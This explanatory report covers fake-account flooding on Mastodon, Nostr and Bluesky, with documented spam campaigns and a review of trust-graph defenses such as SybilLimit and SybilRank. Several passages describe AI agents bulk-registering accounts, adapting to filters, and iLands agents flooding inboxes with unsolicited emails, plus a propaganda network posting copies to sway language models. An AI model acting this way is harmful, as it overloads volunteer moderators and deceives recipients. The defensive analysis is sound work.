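# Trust-graph defenses against AI-driven account flooding in decentralized social networks

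## What are Sybil accounts, and why are decentralized networks open to them?

A Sybil account is one of many accounts that a single party runs while pretending to be many people. One such account does little harm, but ten thousand can fill the replies under a stranger's post, push a topic up a ranking, or leave volunteer moderators with more reports than they can read. This is account flooding, the creation of so many accounts that they swamp a network's readers, moderators or rankings.

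A company that owns its whole network can try to check every new account at one central point, but decentralized social networks have no such point. Mastodon is a federated network, made up of many separately run servers that exchange posts through a shared standard called ActivityPub. Nostr is a relay-based network, where users sign posts with their own cryptographic keys and publish them to independent storage servers called relays. Bluesky is an app built on the AT Protocol, which divides the work of hosting accounts, collecting posts and displaying them among services that anyone may operate. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (Jeong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) puts Mastodon at about 15 million registered accounts by 2024 and Bluesky at more than 25 million users late in that year. *An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network* (Wei and Tyson, 2025) found 1,558,891 Nostr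 keys that had posted in the second half of 2023. The study counts each key as one user because no one can tell from outside how many people hold those keys.

One family of defenses, usually called web of trust, uses the record of who follows or vouches for whom. If no chain of follows leads from people a reader trusts to a given account, the software hides that account, ranks it low or refuses it. A short proof from 2002 shows why such an indirect method is needed and why it can at best limit fake accounts.

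### Douceur's result

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* discusses peer-to-peer systems, which keep copies of a file on several strangers' machines so that no single bad machine can destroy it. This protection fails if those machines are really one machine using several names. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack. Social networks have much the same weakness, since a count of likes or reports means little if one person produced all of them.

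A participant who meets a stranger online has three possible sources of information about them: a trusted agency, the participant's own tests, and the word of other participants. Without a trusted agency, the participant has only the other two.

Two parties can prove they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving a hard computational puzzle for each identity within a time limit. But the weakest honest machine must be able to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can pass ρ times. If a phone can pass, a server with a thousand times its computing power can pass as a thousand people. The tests must also be simultaneous, or the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass them one after another under any number of names. Simultaneous testing is difficult for a social network that people can join at any time.

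Vouching does not fix the scheme. Suppose the rule is to accept anyone for whom *q* accepted participants vouch. Attackers who control *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many others as they please. They can get those *q* identities if there are *q* attackers, or if their pooled machines are strong enough to pass the direct test often enough. If honest participants test newcomers at uncoordinated times, even a lone attacker with the weakest possible machine can get multiple identities accepted by showing a different one to each group of *q* honest participants. With 10,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, the attacker can get 1,000 identities accepted this way.

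A network could keep fakes out without an authority only if everyone had nearly equal resources, everyone tested all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of bad participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at large scale. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* takes the proof to mean that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely, and points out that a central authority would have to ensure that each party gets exactly one identity. A system can also depend on an authority that is easy to overlook. Douceur's example is a storage system that names machines by their internet address, and so relies on whoever hands out the addresses. A cap on sign-ups per address depends on the same authority.

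The proof leaves room for defenses that limit the influence of fake accounts, since it concerns the stricter aim of preventing them. Its vouching rule also gives every accepted participant's word equal weight. Trust-graph methods drop the equal weighting and start from particular accounts that a reader or server operator already has reason to trust, so each reader or operator in effect acts as a small authority. This starting point matters because, as Prost (2026) recounts in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Cheng and Friedman proved that no reputation formula treating all accounts symmetrically can withstand Sybil accounts, while some asymmetric formulas can. How tightly such a formula limits the fakes depends on assumptions about who links to whom.

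### How an account comes into being

Nostr has no sign-up. Nostr's *NIP-01*, the basic protocol specification, defines a user as a key pair, made up of a secret number used to sign posts and a public key that identifies the account. A laptop can generate millions of these pairs offline, and servers have no record of them until they are used to post. The project's home page, Nostr's *An open social protocol with a chance of working*, has a one-line command that publishes a note signed with the secret key 7465.

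A Mastodon user signs up on one server, called the home server, which stores the user's profile and posts. The server's name becomes part of the username. Each server's administrators set their own policy on whom to admit. An attacker can look for servers that admit anyone, or set up and run a new one. Other administrators may respond by blocking the server, but blocking a large server with lax admissions also cuts off its real users.

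The AT Protocol separates identity from hosting. Each user has a permanent identifier, usually recorded in a central directory called PLC, while the account itself is stored on a personal data server, or PDS. A small PDS can run on a cheap rented machine or a Raspberry Pi at home, according to *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Bluesky's designers. AT Protocol's *Network Account Management* explains that an independent PDS has its own sign-up page, with whatever checks against abuse its operator chooses. Bluesky's own servers allow up to 100 new accounts per internet address every five minutes, according to Bluesky's *Rate Limits*. At that rate, one address could open 28,800 accounts a day if no other check stopped it.

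The directory is even less strict, accepting nearly any entry with the correct structure and signature. In March 2026, *Risks of DID:PLC* (Agent IO, 2026) reported more than 17 million entries pointing to a PDS that does not exist. A month later, *AT Protocol PLC directory counter* (gui.do) showed about 22 million such entries out of some 87 million identities. These entries are a nuisance to anyone who copies the directory, but they are not active fake accounts, because an identity without a working server has nowhere to keep posts and so cannot reach readers. The same count shows about 61 million identities on Bluesky's own hosts and, excluding the nonexistent server, only about a million on all others. Although nearly everyone has joined through Bluesky, anyone may run a PDS, so an attacker does not have to sign up through Bluesky.

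### One post, from author to reader

Suppose that Ben writes a post and that Ana, who follows him, reads it.

On Mastodon, Ben's server saves the post and sends a copy to every server where he has followers, including Ana's. Ana's app reads the copy from her server. Strangers can reach her too, because a reply to one of her posts notifies her server even if she doesn't follow the person replying.

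On Nostr, Ben's app signs the post and sends it to several relays of his choice. Each relay reports whether it accepted the post, and the specification defines standard labels for refusals, including "blocked", "rate-limited", "restricted" and "pow" (for proof of work, when the sender has not done enough computation). In the home page's example, two relays accept the note and a third rejects it because the sender is not a paying member. Ana's app then finds the list of relays Ben publishes to, in a format defined by Nostr's *NIP-65*, and requests his posts from those relays. Relays do not communicate with one another, so a refusal by one has no effect on the rest. Wei and Tyson found the average post on 34.6 relays, which suggests that a single refusal does little to limit a post's availability.

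Posts take the longest route in the AT Protocol. Ben's post becomes a record on his PDS. A relay collects updates, including this record, from all the PDSs it connects to and merges them into one public stream. (Nostr's relays instead store posts for readers to fetch.) An indexer called an App View reads the stream, assembles threads, counts likes and builds timelines. Separate services called labelers publish judgments such as "this post is spam", and others called feed generators select posts for custom feeds. Ana's app sends its request to her own PDS, which fetches the result from an App View.

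According to AT Protocol's *Accounts*, each service that passes content along this route may choose which accounts it carries, and it can mark an account as taken down, suspended or throttled. Downstream services normally adopt that status. Readers who disagree with a service can go around it. The newsletter Bluesky Report noted in 2025 that several public relays and alternative App Views were running, enough to use Bluesky without the company's servers. Relays also need less hardware than they once did. About two processor cores and 12 gigabytes of memory can handle the whole network's stream, according to Bluesky's *Relay Sync Updates*.

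The places where a filter can sit differ accordingly.

| Place | Mastodon | Nostr | AT Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of the account | Home server's sign-up page | None | Sign-up page of the PDS; in principle, the identity directory |
| Author's host | Home server's moderators | None | PDS operator |
| Passage through the network | Reader's server, which can refuse an account or an entire server | Each relay, as a post arrives | Relay operator |
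| Indexing and ranking | Reader's server | Search and ranking services, where an app uses them | App View, labelers, feed generators |
| Reader's app | Mutes and blocks | Choice of relays and of accounts to fetch | Choice of labelers and feeds; mutes and blocks |

A feed that contains only accounts Ana follows needs little protection from any of these. According to Nostr's home page, apps on its network fetch only what followed people have written, but replies are harder because an app may fetch anything marked as a reply to her. Mentions, search results and recommendations have the same problem on every network. Strangers can reach a reader uninvited through all these channels, and a flood of fake accounts does most of its damage there.

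### What language models and agents change

Running a thousand accounts used to require writing a lot of text or copying it, and software can detect copies. Prost observes that generative models have made plausible text nearly free. A model can give each account its own biography, interests and tone, so filters that look for repeated wording catch much less.

Agents, meaning models that operate software on their own, can fill in a sign-up form, open the confirmation email and write a sensible answer when a server requires a reason for joining. This makes it easier to create accounts on Mastodon or a PDS. Nostr has never had a sign-up form, so agents improve the posts there but don't make entry easier. Agents also let an attacker respond faster to defenses. If a filter starts hiding new accounts that post links, the agents can detect the drop in replies and stop posting links the same afternoon,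 whereas a person would have had to work out the cause and rewrite a script.

Attention remains scarce. An operator can create any number of accounts, have them follow and praise one another, and direct them all at Ana, but she still decides whether to follow any of them back, and the operator does not control her. The operator can try to earn her follow, buy it or obtain it by deception, but cannot generate it. Trust-graph defenses depend on this difference between creating accounts and gaining real followers, and they would be seriously weakened if agents could win real followers about as easily as they write posts.

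### A small trust graph

A trust graph is a set of accounts joined by links, such as follows, invitations or vouches, that the software treats as signs of trust. Each link points from the person who trusts to the account they trust.

Suppose Ana follows Ben and Chloe, who both follow Dev, and Dev follows Ben. A single operator runs 1,000 fake accounts, X1 to X1000, which all follow one another and Ana. Dev follows X1 because its profile looks real. Farah, a real person who joined yesterday, follows Ana and Dev but has no followers yet.

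Ana's account is the seed, an account assumed to be genuine from which trust spreads along the links. A server operator might use several seeds. Dev's follow of X1 is an attack edge, a link from a real person's account to a Sybil account. The thousand follows that Ana receives from the fakes are not attack edges, because they run from Sybil accounts to a real one, and whoever runs the fakes can create them at will. As Prost summarizes, graph-based defenses generally assume that attack edges are few and that real people are well connected to one another.

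A crude defense would be for Ana's app to show replies only from accounts within three follows of her. Secure Scuttlebutt, an older peer-to-peer network from which Nostr's design descends, had a similar default, which Kleppmann and colleagues describe as a deliberate way to reduce moderation problems. Ben and Chloe are one step from Ana, Dev is two and X1 is three, so one fake, X1, gets through. The other 999 fakes are four steps away and stay hidden. Farah also stays hidden because no chain of follows leads to her. She is a false positive, meaning a real person's account that the defense treats as a Sybil account. Widening the rule to four steps would let in the remaining 999 fakes and still leave Farah out.

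## What have recent floods of fake accounts looked like?

Ana's thousand fakes all behave alike. In some real floods the accounts did too, while in others they arrived a few at a time or never posted anything.

### Scripted spam in 2023 and 2024

On February 16, 2024, accounts with random names began posting spam from small servers running Mastodon or Misskey, a microblogging program popular in Japan. Both programs use the ActivityPub protocol, and the whole network of connected servers is called the fediverse. The campaign lasted almost a week, according to Sunny Garden (2024), the newsletter of one Mastodon server. TechCrunch relayed reports that a quarrel between teenagers on two Japanese-language Discord chat servers had set it off. The teenagers used a script to register accounts in bulk. Fyra Labs' *Cyberbullying Gone Global*, a timeline of the attack, links one group to the first wave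 of spam but cannot prove who sent all the later waves.

The script worked on any server that let anyone register and had nobody watching. Earlier spammers had targeted the largest server, mastodon.social. In May 2023, a campaign for cryptocurrency scams pushed registrations there from about three a minute to 900, Krebs on Security (2023) reported. The spammers used more than 1,500 internet addresses. If registrations were spread evenly, each address made about three every five minutes, far below the 100 that Bluesky's own servers allow per address in that time. Eugen Rochko, then head of Mastodon, considered the 2024 attack harder to moderate because small servers often have fewer moderation tools.

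Most people never saw the spam. *Spammy Saturday* (Smith, 2024) cites a poll of roughly a thousand people in which 6% had received any, though those 6% were getting a lot. According to TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks*, Rochko urged administrators to approve each registration by hand and block disposable email addresses. Mastodon's developers then made closed registration the default and added a feature that closes registration on servers that seem to have no one in charge.

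These changes could not stop accounts that never register anywhere. *Last Week in Fediverse* (2024) reported that in May 2024 someone spammed Bluesky with pro-Trump posts written on Nostr. Two bridges, which are programs that copy posts between networks, carried the posts from Nostr to the fediverse and then to Bluesky, and neither step required a sign-up form. Early reports blamed a bridge called Mostr, but its operators denied this and pointed to an unrelated bridge, momostr.pink, in a statement that Newton (2024) reposted on Nostr.

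The bulk-registration script, or something very like it, came back on October 8, 2024, this time mostly on Misskey servers. The fullest account is *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024), from IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators. A Discord bot opened an account on a server with open registration, then posted in an endless loop, mentioning ten people in each post. Hundreds of thousands of people received notifications. Bridges also carried the posts to Bluesky, and unmanaged groups on Friendica, another fediverse program, boosted them automatically.

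In February moderators had put much of their effort into blocking the servers that sent spam, but they struggled to share the details widely without also informing the spammers. In October fewer than a hundred servers were sending the spam, while up to 30,000 might receive it, so volunteers instead wrote to the operators of the sending servers in English, Japanese and Chinese. After 24 hours only ten servers were still open and spamming. Complaints to hosting companies reduced these to six that nobody was monitoring, and IFTAS added those to a shared blocklist. Almost all the spam had stopped within 48 hours.

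This worked because the spam came from few sources, most of which had an operator who answered messages. An attacker who spread the same accounts over thousands of servers would have been much harder to stop this way. The attackers didn't need a language model, and there is no sign that they used one.

### The sign-up floods of 2026

An early sign of a different approach came in July 2025, when the administrator of a small Mastodon server strongly suspected that a language model was assessing the server, writing applications to join it and then writing posts. *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* describes detailed, plausible applications, followed by posts that linked to a company's market reports. One post summarized a report on the interior design market as if it contained decorating tips. The evidence is circumstantial and rests on the style of the writing, mistakes like the decorating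 tips, and the expense of having a person do so much research to reach so few readers.

On August 30, 2026, Szell (2026) announced that attempted sign-ups at the Mastodon server datasci.social had risen by more than 1,000% in recent weeks, and attributed the rise to AI bots. On a small server, the starting number may have been low. The server added a rule that only humans may join, which Szell expected the bots to ignore. Szell (2026) does not explain how the administrators recognized AI, so the increase is better established than its cause.

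Within two weeks, administrators elsewhere were dealing with a wave of registrations they called Boom Protocol, after the name "BoomProtocolProbe". IFTAS's *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026) collects their reports. One administrator required approval for any username containing "bp" and rejected dozens by hand, then used Cloudflare, a service that screens traffic before it reaches a server, to block sign-up requests sent with a particular programming library. The filter blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours, or roughly one every eight minutes. This was far below the 900 a minute at mastodon.social in 2023, but many servers were receiving them.

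The attacker changed approach several times within days. "Each mitigation is quickly overcome," IFTAS wrote, and it asked administrators to exchange details privately because the attacker might be reading their public posts. One administrator had a working fix that took two minutes to install but would share it only by direct message. This secrecy slows the attacker's learning, but it also keeps the fix from the administrators with the fewest contacts, who may need it most.

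Approval queues held back many of the accounts. But fake applications pile up in the queues until they bury the real ones, as Spiegel (2026) explains in *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか*, a Japanese blog post about sign-up spam. The flood can therefore keep people like Farah out even if no fake account gets in.

Spiegel also quotes a notice from Mastodon's engineers, who warned that a remedy would probably require deep changes to sign-up and might break registration from existing apps. On November 26 Mastodon (2026) announced that version 5.0 would deprecate the interface that lets apps register users directly. Few apps had ever used it, but recent attackers had. Apps will instead send new users through the authorization step that they already use for logging in. The old interface is discouraged but still available for now. Its eventual removal will make registration harder for simple scripts, but an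 agent that can operate a browser can register without it.

The role of AI in Boom Protocol is uncertain. IFTAS lists the campaign on its website under "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation", but its advisory contains no evidence that a model was used. The known traces are consistent with an ordinary script, since many of the names followed a pattern and the requests came from a common library. The attack changed quickly, which could mean that an AI agent was revising the script, but a person monitoring the attack could also have made the changes.

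Volunteers do most of this moderation work. IFTAS surveyed more than 400 fediverse servers, which together hold about a third of all known accounts, and found that moderators' main challenges were automated spam campaigns and generative-AI agents. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, reports that 27% of respondents had felt close to burnout in the past year and another 14% had experienced it. About 60% wanted to hand bot and spam defense to shared services. Hof also describes an October spam attack from hijacked accounts on the server TechHub, where moderators could not simply ban the senders because the accounts belonged to real users. The attack would also have been hard to stop with a trust graph, because hijacked accounts keep their real followers.

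### Agents that introduce themselves

The clearest cases of AI involvement come from agents that identify themselves. On September 16, 2026, jaz (2026), of the Mastodon server toot.wales, published an email signed by an agent named Arkady. Arkady had registered an account that afternoon before reading the bot policy, under which the server asks agents for a $100 setup fee, $10 per message and the name of a responsible human. In the email, Arkady apologized, said it could not meet those terms, and asked for the account to be deleted. There is little reason to doubt that an AI sent the email, although anyone can sign one that way. The account never posted and only took up a moderator's time.

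iLands is a platform on which people create AI agents that try to earn money to pay for their own computing. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, said in early September that it had more than 27,000 agents (statement reproduced in Smith, 2026). Each new agent starts with about $3 to $10 in credit and spends about 23 cents a day, so an agent that earns nothing can run for two to six weeks.

The agents look for work mainly by email. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen messages to one journalist in three days, most offering research for around $25. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who works on AI consciousness, counted about 40 in a week. Tang apologized to Sebo and said a review had found no platform instruction or human coordination behind the emails. The company added an unsubscribe link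 and began considering limits on how often agents may write and how many may contact the same person.

If Tang is right, Sebo's inbox filled up because many separate agents each judged him a good prospect. A filter that looks for accounts under common control might not catch them. They are also not Sybil accounts in the usual sense, since the agents do not pretend to be separate people.

Social media was a smaller part of their activity. By October 23, iLands counted 77,508 active agents, of which 5,210 had ever posted, interacted or updated a profile on X. One Mastodon moderator, proprietor (2026), connected iLands with sign-up spam on other servers, but said their own server had escaped because it makes newcomers "knock first". The post does not mention Boom Protocol, and no evidence links iLands to that campaign.

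### Portal Kombat's few accounts a day

IFTAS began tracking a set of suspicious Mastodon accounts on September 15, 2025. In *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025), IFTAS said it believed the accounts were linked to Portal Kombat, also called the Pravda network, which spreads pro-Russian propaganda. IFTAS now treats the link as established and describes the network as sponsored by the Russian state.

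The accounts used disposable email addresses and stayed silent after registration, sometimes for a week or more. They then followed about a dozen other accounts and the account that operates a bridge to Bluesky, which copied their posts there. Some impersonated news outlets such as the BBC and Euronews, and they often posted in the main language of their host server. Their identical usernames and posting schedules were easier to see on Bluesky, where the posts arrived together, than on scattered Mastodon servers.

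IFTAS had counted 571 Portal Kombat accounts by October 25 and 2,500 by April 17, 2026, an average of about eleven new accounts a day across all the servers it was watching. At the peak of the 2023 attack, mastodon.social received as many registrations in three minutes as Portal Kombat had accumulated in seven months.

The accounts were hard to remove even though their number grew slowly. IFTAS stopped reporting them one by one because it took too long, and several server operators refused to act or never answered. When a reader asked how a decentralized system would react to such an attack, IFTAS answered "Not very well." In the same reply, it estimated that roughly 40% of the known accounts were still online and that only about 5% of servers had blocked the unmanaged servers where the accounts had taken over.

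In November 2026 the Portal Kombat network turned to the AT Protocol and began registering accounts on personal data servers with open sign-up. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) warns operators to expect only a handful of new accounts a day, too few to trip a rate limit. It recommends invite codes, a CAPTCHA at sign-up, and a check for throwaway email addresses. It advises operators who aren't monitoring their servers to close registration altogether.

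IFTAS has described automation on Mastodon but has not shown that AI runs the accounts. According to the advisory, the network publishes thousands of copies of the same post to overwhelm large language models with pro-Russian material. If that is the aim, the accounts don't need human readers, and hiding their posts from Ana would do nothing to defeat it.

### Accounts that only follow or like

In autumn 2026, Post-X Society, a Dutch group that investigates online influence campaigns, tried to attract fake accounts by running an AT Protocol server that anyone could join. Its *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026) reports that 223 fake accounts registered in two months, with weekly registrations rising from about seven in early September to 53 in November. Their usernames combined a name with stray letters and digits. None of them posted, but each followed about 36 accounts, often the same ones, for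 a total of some 8,000 follows.

The accounts they followed included impersonators of a US political commentator and a Texas senator, and a supposed expert in recovering hacked accounts who approached victims to offer help. A few thousand followers make such a profile more convincing. Post-X Society could not determine whether the people behind these profiles had paid for the follows. Bluesky had banned 167 of the 223 by the time of the report. The group ran the server, so it had an unusually complete view, but one trap is not enough to tell how common such accounts are elsewhere.

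Post-X Society's earlier investigation, *Like-legers op BlueSky* (2026), found 113 accounts giving fake likes, all created between 11:43 and 12:02 on July 6, 2026. At that rate, about 30 accounts every five minutes, a single internet address could have created them all within Bluesky's cap. The accounts never posted, but they all liked the same 61 posts. Many of those posts came from players of Wolvesville, a phone game that awards badges to people whose Bluesky posts about it reach 50, 150, 250 or 500 likes. One post from an account with a single follower had 357 likes.

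Investigators found the cluster by looking for accounts that acted at the same moment, then checking when those accounts had registered and what they liked. There was no writing to examine, so a language model would have added little to either operation, and Post-X Society reports no sign of one.

### Bursts, slow registration and manufactured followers

Leaving aside iLands and the hijacked accounts at TechHub, the attacks fall into three groups according to how they do their damage.

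Bursts rely on high volume in a short time. Examples include the spam waves of 2023 and 2024 and the sign-up floods at datasci.social and under the Boom Protocol name. They test sign-up controls, such as rate limits and approval queues, and how fast operators can react. A trust graph can easily filter the posts from a burst. An account created ten minutes ago will rarely have a real follower, so Ana's app can hide its mentions without checking their content. But the graph offers a moderator little help with a queue of applicants, because nobody has followed any of them yet and Farah's application looks much like the script's.

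Portal Kombat registers accounts slowly, which defeats controls that react to speed. Stopping it then depends on whether anyone is looking after the server and whether a trust score can still limit accounts that have existed for months. Each account follows a dozen others, which doesn't raise its own score, but follows from real people would, and a patient attacker has time to collect them. When an operation is aimed at language models, however, the filtering has to happen on the servers and relays that host or carry the posts, because a filter in a reader's app leaves the public copies in place.

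Any ranking that simply counts followers and likes will fail when they are manufactured, as the Wolvesville posts show. A score that starts from Ana would normally ignore all 223 of the trap server's accounts, but fake followers can still affect it indirectly by fooling real users. An impostor with 3,000 fake followers looks established, and if Dev is fooled into following it, that follow is an attack edge like the one to X1.

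## How can a graph of trust limit fake accounts, and on what assumptions?

Dev's follow of X1 is the only link from Ana's real contacts to the thousand fakes, and it would still be the only one if their operator created another million accounts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan note in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (2025) that an attacker has little control over how the fakes connect to real people.

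Trust-graph methods turn this into a numerical limit. If trust can reach fake accounts only through attack edges, and each attack edge can carry only a limited amount of trust, the damage depends on the number of attack edges and hardly at all on the number of fake accounts.

Counting steps from Ana gives no such limit, since allowing a fourth step let in all thousand fakes. *Attack resistant trust metrics* (Levien, 2002) starts from an even simpler rule, which accepts anyone connected to the seed by a chain of links of any length. Under that rule, one attack edge lets in any number of fakes.

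### Advogato's maximum-flow metric

Levien built Advogato, a community website for free-software developers, whose members certified one another. The certifications determined who could post.

Levien argued that a rule that judges accounts one at a time will fail. Suppose the least-connected account that the rule accepts has three people vouching for it. An attacker who takes over those three people's accounts can make them vouch for a fake. The fake then has the same position in the graph as the real account had, so the rule has to accept it, along with any further fakes added the same way. Advogato instead judged all accounts in a single calculation, where they competed for a limited supply of trust.

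The supply flows like water from the seed along the links. Each account has a capacity, the most water that can enter it, and accounts further from the seed have smaller capacities. An account that receives water sends one unit to a common drain and can pass the rest to the accounts it vouches for. The software finds the largest total flow the capacities allow and accepts every account that sent its unit to the drain.

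Suppose Ana has a capacity of 8, and accounts one, two, three and four steps from her have capacities of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Ben and Chloe each use one unit and pass others on to Dev, who can take in 3. He uses one and passes two to X1. X1 uses one and passes the last to one other fake, so only two of the thousand fakes get in.

Dev can never admit more fakes than his capacity minus one. This holds even if someone hijacks his account and follows 500 fakes from it, which makes the metric useful against attacks like the one at TechHub. But the damage depends on where the attack edge is. Ben has a larger capacity than Dev, so tricking Ben could let in three fakes.

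The competition can also exclude real people. If Dev follows a real newcomer as well as X1, the newcomer and the fakes compete for the same two units, and nothing in the calculation favors the newcomer. A new link can even push out an account the metric had accepted, although Levien notes that the total number accepted never falls as links are added. Farah receives no units because nobody follows her.

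When Levien wrote the thesis, Advogato had been running for about 18 months and had over 1,000 active accounts, with very little spam or trolling. Levien called this strong anecdotal evidence, but the site was small and specialized, so attackers may not have tried hard.

### SybilGuard's random routes

Advogato's calculation needs the whole graph in one place. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) was designed for peer-to-peer systems in which participants know only their own friends. Links are mutual and are meant to represent strong ties, such as those between relatives or colleagues. To apply it to the small graph, we assume that the follows among Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and X1 all go both ways.

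Each account sets up a random table in advance that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one. For example, Dev's table might always send routes arriving from X1 on to Chloe. A path that follows these tables is called a random route. It resembles a random walk, except that two routes that cross the same link in the same direction stay together from then on.

To check a stranger, Ana compares her route with the stranger's. Both routes have a fixed length of *w* steps. She accepts the stranger if the routes meet and the account at the meeting point confirms that it has the stranger's key on record.

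Two real people's routes will usually meet, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. If Ana and the stranger each drew 1,000 accounts at random from a million, their lists would share one account on average. Lists twice as long would almost always overlap. Neighboring accounts on a route are not independent random draws, so routes have to be somewhat longer than this, on the order of √n·log n for *n* users.

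A fake's route has to cross an attack edge before it can meet Ana's. The thousand fakes' routes all cross from X1 to Dev, then follow the same path through Chloe. They can differ only in how many steps they have left when they cross, from 1 to *w*. SybilGuard allows one account for each of those numbers, so at most *w* fakes get in per attack edge.

The drawback of long routes is that Ana's own route may enter the fakes' part of the network, where the attacker can arrange as many meetings as it likes. For a route that starts at a random real account, the chance of entering that part is at most *gw/n*, where *g* is the number of attack edges. With 100 attack edges, a million users and routes of 2,000 steps, the chance could be as high as 20%. The full protocol gives each account several routes, so Ana depends less on any one of them.

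### SybilLimit's shorter routes

*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaced the long route with many short ones. In its simulation of a million accounts, each account had 10,000 routes of ten steps, each using a separate set of tables. A stranger registers a key at the last link of each of their routes, and passes the main test if one of those links is also the last link of one of Ana's routes.

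A short calculation shows why this admits fewer fakes. Suppose each account has *r* routes of *w* steps in a network with *m* links. One attack edge lets the attacker register at most *w* keys in each set of tables, or *rw* keys in total. Each of Ana's *r* routes is about equally likely to end on any of the 2*m* combinations of link and direction. The expected number of matches between Ana and the fakes is therefore at most *r* × *rw* / (2*m*). Since *r* is proportional to √*m*, *m* cancels out and the bound is proportional to *w*, which is on the order of log *n*.

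A ten-step route rarely reaches the fake accounts, but Ana has 10,000 routes. With 100 attack edges, up to ten of them would be expected to do so, and the attacker controls the outcome of those routes. SybilLimit therefore applies a second test, which limits how many strangers any one route can admit relative to the average across all her routes.

### What 100 attack edges allow

For a million users, √n is 1,000 and log₂ n is about 20. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show only how the two methods scale. Yu and colleagues' simulations on an artificial network of a million accounts give a better idea of the actual numbers.

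| Fake accounts accepted | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, per attack edge | √n·log n, about 20,000 | log n, about 20 |
| Formula, 100 attack edges | About 2,000,000 | About 2,000 |
| Simulation, per attack edge | About 1,900 | About 10 |
| Simulation, scaled to 100 attack edges | About 190,000 | About 1,000 |

At the simulated rates, 100 attack edges would make fakes about 16% of the accounts SybilGuard accepts, but only 0.1% of those SybilLimit accepts. Yu and colleagues estimate that the attacker would need about 500 attack edges against SybilGuard, and nearly 100,000 against SybilLimit, for the fakes to outnumber real users.

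There isn't much room to improve on SybilLimit. An attacker can attach a small, fixed number of fake accounts to each attack edge without noticeably changing how random walks spread through the network. Yu and colleagues proved that any method relying only on that spread must accept some of them.

These limits are much more useful against a flood of fake accounts than against an operation that adds them slowly. If an attacker had a million fakes and 100 attack edges, SybilLimit would reject nearly all of the fakes. But Portal Kombat had only 2,500 known accounts after seven months, and at ten accepted accounts per attack edge, 250 links from real people could be enough to get them all accepted.

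The same idea can limit what accounts do instead of how many get in. Boshmaf's *A Quick Survey of Social Network-based Sybil Defenses* describes Ostra, a system that assigns credit to each link. A message can go through only if some chain of links from sender to recipient has credit left, and sending it uses some up. The amount of spam then depends on the credit available on the attack edges, however many fake accounts are sending it. However, an attacker with enough credit can block real people's messages by using up the credit on links they need.

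### SybilRank

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed SybilRank for a company that can see its entire friendship graph (*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*). It ranks accounts by trustworthiness so that human inspectors can start with the least trustworthy.

The company picks some seeds and divides a fixed amount of trust equally among them. In each round, every account splits all its trust equally among its friends and receives shares from them in return. The trust of account *v* after round *i* is

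T_i(v) = the sum, over all friends u of v, of T_(i−1)(u) / deg(u)

where deg(*u*) is the number of friends that *u* has. If the total amount of trust is 1, this is also the probability that a random walk starting from a random seed will be at *v* after *i* steps. Repeating the calculation in this way is known as power iteration.

If the rounds continued indefinitely, trust would spread through the whole graph and each account's share would depend only on its number of friends. SybilRank therefore stops after about log n rounds, when trust should have spread fairly evenly among real people but little should have leaked through the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends. Without this step, popular accounts would outrank those with few friends, and fakes could raise their scores by befriending one another.

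Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five real accounts and four fakes. Two of the real accounts start with a total of 648 units of trust. After four rounds, the fakes hold a total of 98 units, and every real account has more trust per friend than any fake. After more than fifty rounds, every account has 27 units per friend, so the ranking can no longer separate real accounts from fakes.

If the attack edges are placed at random, the number of fakes that SybilRank ranks above real users is on the order of log n per attack edge, as with SybilLimit. But it needs much less computation. A cluster of eleven rented machines ranked an artificial network of 160 million accounts in under 33 hours.

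Accuracy falls as attack edges increase. In one simulation, Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts. With 1,500 attack edges, a random real account ranked above a random fake only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random ordering.

### The test at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues also tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. Tuenti received about 12,000 user reports of abusive accounts a day and employed 14 people to review the reported accounts. Only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake.

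The researchers used a snapshot of the complete friendship graph from August 2011, with about 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion links. They used software to group closely connected accounts into communities, manually checked about a hundred accounts from these communities, and used those that passed as seeds. Before running SybilRank, they removed links from accounts with extremely large numbers of friends, because those accounts might have been well-maintained fakes, and set aside very new users.

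Cao and colleagues inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that all were fake. Higher in the ranking, they checked random samples of 100 from each block of 50,000 accounts. The lowest block appeared to be entirely fake, and about 90% of the lowest 200,000 accounts were fake. Above that, the share of fakes dropped to about 50% and then to about 10%. They attribute the drop to fakes that had befriended many real users and so ranked higher.

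Inspecting those 200,000 accounts would take about 570 hours and uncover about 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours. The comparison probably overstates SybilRank's advantage somewhat, since people also report real users who annoy them, but it is still strong evidence that a trust graph can direct inspectors to fakes on a large, real network.

The Tuenti test is weaker evidence for removing accounts automatically. If 10% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were real, automatic suspension would have shut out about 20,000 people. The test also can't show how many fakes SybilRank missed, because Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential.

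The task was probably easier on Tuenti than it would be on Mastodon, Nostr or Bluesky, because Tuenti friendships were mutual and people could join only by invitation, which gave every account at least one link from the start. The test also excluded very new users, so it provides little evidence about people like Farah.

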